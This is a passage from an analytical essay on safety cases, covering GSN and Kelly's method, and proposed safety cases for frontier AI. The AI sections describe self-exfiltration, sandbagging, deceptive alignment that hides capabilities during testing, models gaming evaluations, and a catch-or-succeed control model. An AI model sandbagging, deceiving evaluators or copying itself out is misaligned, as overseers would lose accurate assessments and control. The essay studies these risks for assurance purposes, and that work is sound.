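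Authors using the notation address doubt through *confidence arguments*. They place a small black square, called an assurance claim point, on a link or an element to refer the reader to a separate argument for trusting it. In the pump example, the author justifies trust in the hazard log by arguing that qualified people searched for hazards using a rigorous and clearly defined process, and that others reviewed the result. Hawkins keeps confidence arguments out of the main argument, where every claim has to concern the causes of a hazard, because mixing the two tends to produce large, rambling arguments.

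Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument makes doubt easier to see, but people can follow a good process and still miss a hazard. Hawkins therefore also wants users to report new hazards once the pump is in service. A confidence argument is no more deductive than the safety argument it supports, so a reviewer could ask for a further argument for trusting it, and so on until somebody decides that the support is good enough.

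Better hazard analysis would probably help more than another layer of argument, and it is compatible with GSN. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani combined the notation with System Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson's own technique for finding hazardous control actions, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*.

Some safety arguments fail because the reasoning is bad, even when the evidence is good. Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments in 2006. GSN bans loops, which rules out the simplest kind of circular argument, and software can check for them. Other fallacies don't show in the shape of the diagram. For example, if an author supports a claim about the new version of a program with tests of the old one, the goal, the arrow and the solution look the same as they would in a sound argument.

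### Evidence that the method works

Most of these replies are advice on using safety cases better. Whether safety cases work at all is an empirical question, and Habli and colleagues, who had reason to want a favourable answer, called the evidence weak. They found little serious research into whether the effort put into safety cases would do more good elsewhere. One proposed alternative is to write detailed, prescriptive standards for each field.

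A key study of assurance cases, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA in 2017, relied on existing literature, very little of it systematic, and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. The researchers extracted seven claims from these sources, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. But self-reports cannot establish that these claims are true. Habli and colleagues regarded reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

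Evidence about the notation is also scarce. Holloway, who finds diagrams like GSN's confusing, rewrote the control-system argument in five text formats, from ordinary prose to something like a geometry proof. He had not evaluated them, and in 2008 he knew of no experiment that had adequately compared ways of presenting a safety argument. He recalled that the clearest safety case in his earlier work with Greenwell was in prose. He expected text to prevail over diagrams eventually, but 17 years later Hawkins still described GSN as the most common notation for safety arguments.

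Neither Habli and colleagues nor Hawkins cites a controlled test of the six steps. The case for the procedure rests on its logic and on the experience of people who use it.

Habli and colleagues explained why good studies are difficult. They outlined one that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the records that an existing aviation software standard requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well the engineers understood how software could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. The results might differ between systems, since a more rigorous argument might add little for a familiar wheel-braking program but a lot for an aircraft that taxis itself.

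Such a study would be expensive, and no manager is likely to pay to assure the same system three times. The accidents that matter most are also extremely rare. So although the three would have preferred experiments, they thought observing real projects would be more practical.

A test of the six steps alone could be much smaller. Researchers could teach the procedure to one of two groups of engineers, then give both groups the same fictional machine, with incomplete evidence and a hazard missing from the list. Counting how many of these gaps each group noticed would test the premise that writing claims down exposes gaps, though it would not measure accidents.

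## Proposed safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) set out how a developer could argue that its AI systems will not cause a catastrophe. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) recommended safety cases both for companies' own decisions and for regulation. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, adopted safety cases as a research programme. Some of its staff helped write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), which covers cyberattacks. Its researchers then listed open questions in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl et al., 2025).

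Two works respond to this research. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), at the University of York, criticise it and offer their own GSN argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Australia's national science agency, offers templates designed for AI.

| Proposal | Notation | Way of building the argument | Use of Kelly's work |
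|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | GSN | Six steps modelled on failure modes and effects analysis | Cites the GSN standard, but not his thesis |
| Buhl and colleagues | None prescribed | Four components (scope, objectives, arguments, evidence) in no set procedure | Cites a later chapter of his on what a safety case contains |
| Goemans and colleagues | CAE | From the objective to risk models, test tasks and results | Cites him on notation |
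| Feakins and colleagues | GSN | Risk assessment first, then the argument | Cites his thesis as a source for GSN |
| Lee and colleagues | CAE | Reusable templates and patterns | Cites him on types of argument structure |

Work on frontier AI safety cases has adopted GSN, but largely without Kelly's six-step method. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton and colleagues treated even the choice of notation as an open problem. The five proposals in the table are templates, sketches and advice, not safety cases for actual frontier models, so a reader can only test whether their arguments would hold if a developer supplied the evidence.

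### A different six steps

Clymer and colleagues also have six steps, though the matching number seems to be a coincidence:

1. Define the whole collection of AI models, other software and people, and the setting in which the developer wants to deploy it.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes, such as a model copying itself off the company's servers.
3. Justify any claims about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the model.
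4. Divide the collection into subsystems.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Assess the risk that subsystems cause one together.

A developer goes through these steps once to decide what to make claims about, whereas an author repeats Kelly's steps at every level of the argument to write each claim and decide what to attach to it. These steps are stricter in some places. Step 3 here requires support for assumptions, while Kelly's step 4 lets an author record them without it. Step 6 here also covers interactions that the GSN standard's example of dividing a system leaves out. However, none of these six steps requires the developer to check each claim for undefined terms or explain why a set of sub-claims is enough. A developer could use Kelly's method within each of these steps.

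Step 5 involves some mathematics. If each of *n* subsystems had the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 subsystems and *p* = 0.1%, that is about 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this model because a developer who catches one attempt can shut down the other systems. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the developer catches it with probability *c*, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. If attempts continue until one succeeds or the developer catches one, the chance *P* of a success is:

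P = s + (1 − s − c)P, so P = s / (s + c)

With *s* = 1% and *c* = 19%, *P* is 5%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is wrong because a system that fails unnoticed may learn from the failure. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the AI some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. They also suggest that developers could put a probability on every claim in the GSN diagram and combine the probabilities, a kind of calculation that GSN's designers chose to leave out.

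### An argument that the model is too weak

Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, because developers already tested models for dangerous capabilities.

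Goemans and colleagues worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. They chose CAE because they thought its diagrams would be easier for newcomers than GSN's. Their argument has four stages:

- The objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- A *risk model* combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI helps a technically minded person with little knowledge of security to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, as well as someone with one to three years' experience could.
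- *Proxy tasks* stand in for the real attack. Here they are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
- The evaluation has to show that the model scores below a threshold set by what people at each skill level can do.

The last stage also needs an argument that the testers got the model's best performance. They may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

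In most places where the template splits a claim into parts, it includes a side-claim that the parts cover everything. This makes some of the assumptions easy to find, and at least one of them looks wrong. Goemans and colleagues divide all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and give no evidence that these cover every case, on the grounds that the two are opposites and the claim is true by logic. But they define a conventional attack as one using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as a future one using speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. An attack that people have already seen but do not yet understand well fits neither definition. Kelly's second step, checking the terms in a claim, would probably have revealed this gap.

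Feakins and colleagues criticise a different part of the template, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The evidence sits directly beneath this claim, with no argument in between. GSN allows this if the evidence matches the claim, but here the evidence is monitoring for new attacks, a plan for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. Good monitoring would show that the developer is likely to notice a novel attack, but it would not show that there is no risk of one. Kelly's remedy would be to weaken the claim to something like "the developer will detect and stop novel attacks before they cause unacceptable harm". Even that would need more support, because Goemans and colleagues themselves point out that harm could come faster than the response and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

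Buhl and colleagues also expected models to cross the dangerous thresholds eventually, after which developers would need an argument other than inability. Frontier models have become much better at hacking since 2024, so this particular inability argument would now be hard to make for the strongest ones.

### The GSN argument from York

The top goal of Feakins and colleagues is "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". The argument beneath it examines two hazardous events, meaning events that can cause harm:

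- *CBRN capabilities*: the model can help someone to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- *Deceptive alignment*: the model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones.

For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. The evidence for each resulting goal comes from published AI safety research. This includes work on removing dangerous material from training data, classifiers that block harmful requests, and *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

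Feakins and colleagues do not mention Kelly's six steps, but the steps are a fair test of the result.

The top goal is stricter than Kelly's "acceptably safe" because "does not lead to" leaves no room for tolerable risk, although much of their paper is about deciding how much remaining risk to accept. It is also looser, because "catastrophic" leaves out every lesser harm. It names no setting, whereas the press goal named the plant. Definitions rightly accompany the top goal, and the definition of "catastrophic" matters a lot. Feakins and colleagues criticise Clymer and colleagues for a definition that involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. A reader could ask the same about their own top goal.

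The strategy is the same as for the press, an argument over identified hazards, and it depends just as heavily on the list being complete. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that these are two of many possible events. To establish the top goal, a real safety case would need to cover the others and include a separate goal claiming that the search for them was adequate. It would also have to address the connection between these two events. A deceptively aligned model might hide what it knows about weapons during testing, so the evidence about CBRN capabilities is only as reliable as the evidence about deception.

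It is less clear why controls at three stages should be enough to control an event. They might be layers of defence, any one of which would suffice, or the argument might need all three to work. Feakins and colleagues say the combined argument provides evidence that developers have controlled the events "as thoroughly as possible for deployment". That is a claim about effort, and a developer could do everything possible and still release a model that leads to a catastrophe.

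The evidence is the weakest part. Step 6 requires evidence about the system named in the top goal, but research papers mostly show that a technique worked on some other model. For example, Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is a good reason to try the technique, but to support a claim about a new model, the developer would have to train that model with it and report the results. Feakins and colleagues also insist that GSN solutions refer to data or results, yet one of the listed sources is an essay on how likely deceptive alignment is, which offers an argument rather than data.

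The diagram uses GSN's symbols for elements that still need to be developed or made concrete, so it is not presented as a finished safety case. It is more useful as a pattern, and a developer who tried to complete it would quickly see which results were missing.

Their short example of risk reduction has a similar gap. Training data contains some material relevant to CBRN weapons, and developers cannot remove all of it. They therefore train the model on human feedback, which is imperfect, and add deliberative alignment to reduce the remaining risk. The person responsible may then accept the increase in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that human feedback can cause. Sycophancy is a side effect of the treatment, however, and the example does not state how much CBRN risk is left or who should accept it.

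### Justifying a finished model

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" for something narrower. In their view, most of the AI proposals justify a model after its development, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they say, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, rather than because it didn't crash in testing. They want a safety case to cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a design whose reasoning people cannot read. They warn that a safety case that omits such choices could become the kind of paper exercise that the Nimrod Review condemned.

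The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues well, since they focused on deployment decisions and added only that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who advised developers to sketch the safety case when planning a training run, use the sketch to choose safeguards, and keep records that might later serve as evidence. They also said that after release, developers should check the safety case's estimates, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, against what happens. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief. They note that Hilton and colleagues also discuss development, but they object to that group's idea of a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because the stages affect one another.

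Lee and colleagues provide a better defence of testing finished models, although they were not replying to this criticism. Engineers specify what an aircraft should do before they build it, whereas AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. A record of careful decisions during training is therefore weaker evidence about the finished model than a similar record would be about an aircraft, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests.

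Tests may not be able to support a safety argument for long. Buhl and colleagues expected that models might learn to change their behaviour to pass evaluations, in which case developers would need evidence from the training process or from inside the model. Their view is close to the York position. Feakins and colleagues seem right that the argument should cover development, but the aerospace comparison makes the evidence sound easier to get than it is.

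Lee and colleagues also note that many organisations build products on a model that another company owns and can update without notice. Even if an author follows Kelly's step 2 and names the version that the argument covers, that context can be out of date a week later, and the diagram will not show it. Lee and colleagues propose linking safety claims to live measurements, so that a change in the model prompts a review.

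The other problem is that there is often no correct answer to test an AI system against. Developers then argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have been formally certified. Kelly's sketch for a new braking system included a similar comparison with existing brakes, which only helps if the existing brakes are acceptable.

The York researchers hope to build on wider AI assurance work, including *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which Habli and six others published in 2025. They cite it for the view that a safety case should continue throughout a system's life.

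### Arguing for safety or reporting risk

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who objects to safety cases because he expects "bad epistemic effects" from putting researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He also doubts that safety cases would change companies' behaviour much, especially at the less responsible ones. He wrote a 2025 post on the subject, titled *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*.

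This is Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, applied to AI companies. It may be more serious there, because the same researchers often design the tests, run them and interpret the results. In their own template, Goemans and colleagues list the related danger that evaluators under commercial pressure will choose tasks the model does badly.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case, properly done, consists of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. They think his objection applies to the AI version of safety cases and matches their own criticism of it. This does not fully answer him, because someone who collects evidence throughout development under the heading "the system does not lead to catastrophic impact" is still working towards a conclusion chosen at the start.

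Clymer and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, taken from the debate over Leveson and the Nimrod. A team of outside experts would write a *risk case*, arguing that the system is dangerous, and reviewers would read it alongside the safety case. They want regulators to fund these experts so that the risk case gets at least as much effort as the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point shows that the combination would work badly. Unlike Hawkins's method, the combination would not rely on authors to object to their own arguments.

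Another defence of safety cases does not depend on their authors being impartial. The same discussion of priorities cites Lucas Texeira and colleagues, who value safety cases as "boundary objects", shared documents that help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together. An argument can do this even if it fails, provided it is clear enough for people to see where they disagree.

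### What developers publish

Frontier AI companies publish two kinds of document that resemble safety cases. A *safety framework* is a company's policy for measuring and reducing the risks of all its frontier models. A *system card* reports the tests and safeguards for one model. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of what parts of a safety case might contain.

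A framework covers a company's models in general and does not argue that any particular one is safe, so it is not a safety case. Many frameworks set capability levels that require stronger safeguards. Feakins and colleagues compare these with safety integrity levels, like those assigned to the protection systems in the GSN standard's example. Integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, whereas AI companies set their own capability levels under voluntary commitments.

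System cards come closer to being safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues think they arguably already contain implicit inability arguments. If a card reports that a model scored below the company's threshold for helping with biological weapons, the reader has the evidence and can guess the conclusion. To turn this into a safety case, the company would also have to argue that the threshold is in the right place, that the test measures the ability that matters, and that nobody will improve the model enough after release to cross the threshold. Kelly found that industrial safety reports also left out the argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion.
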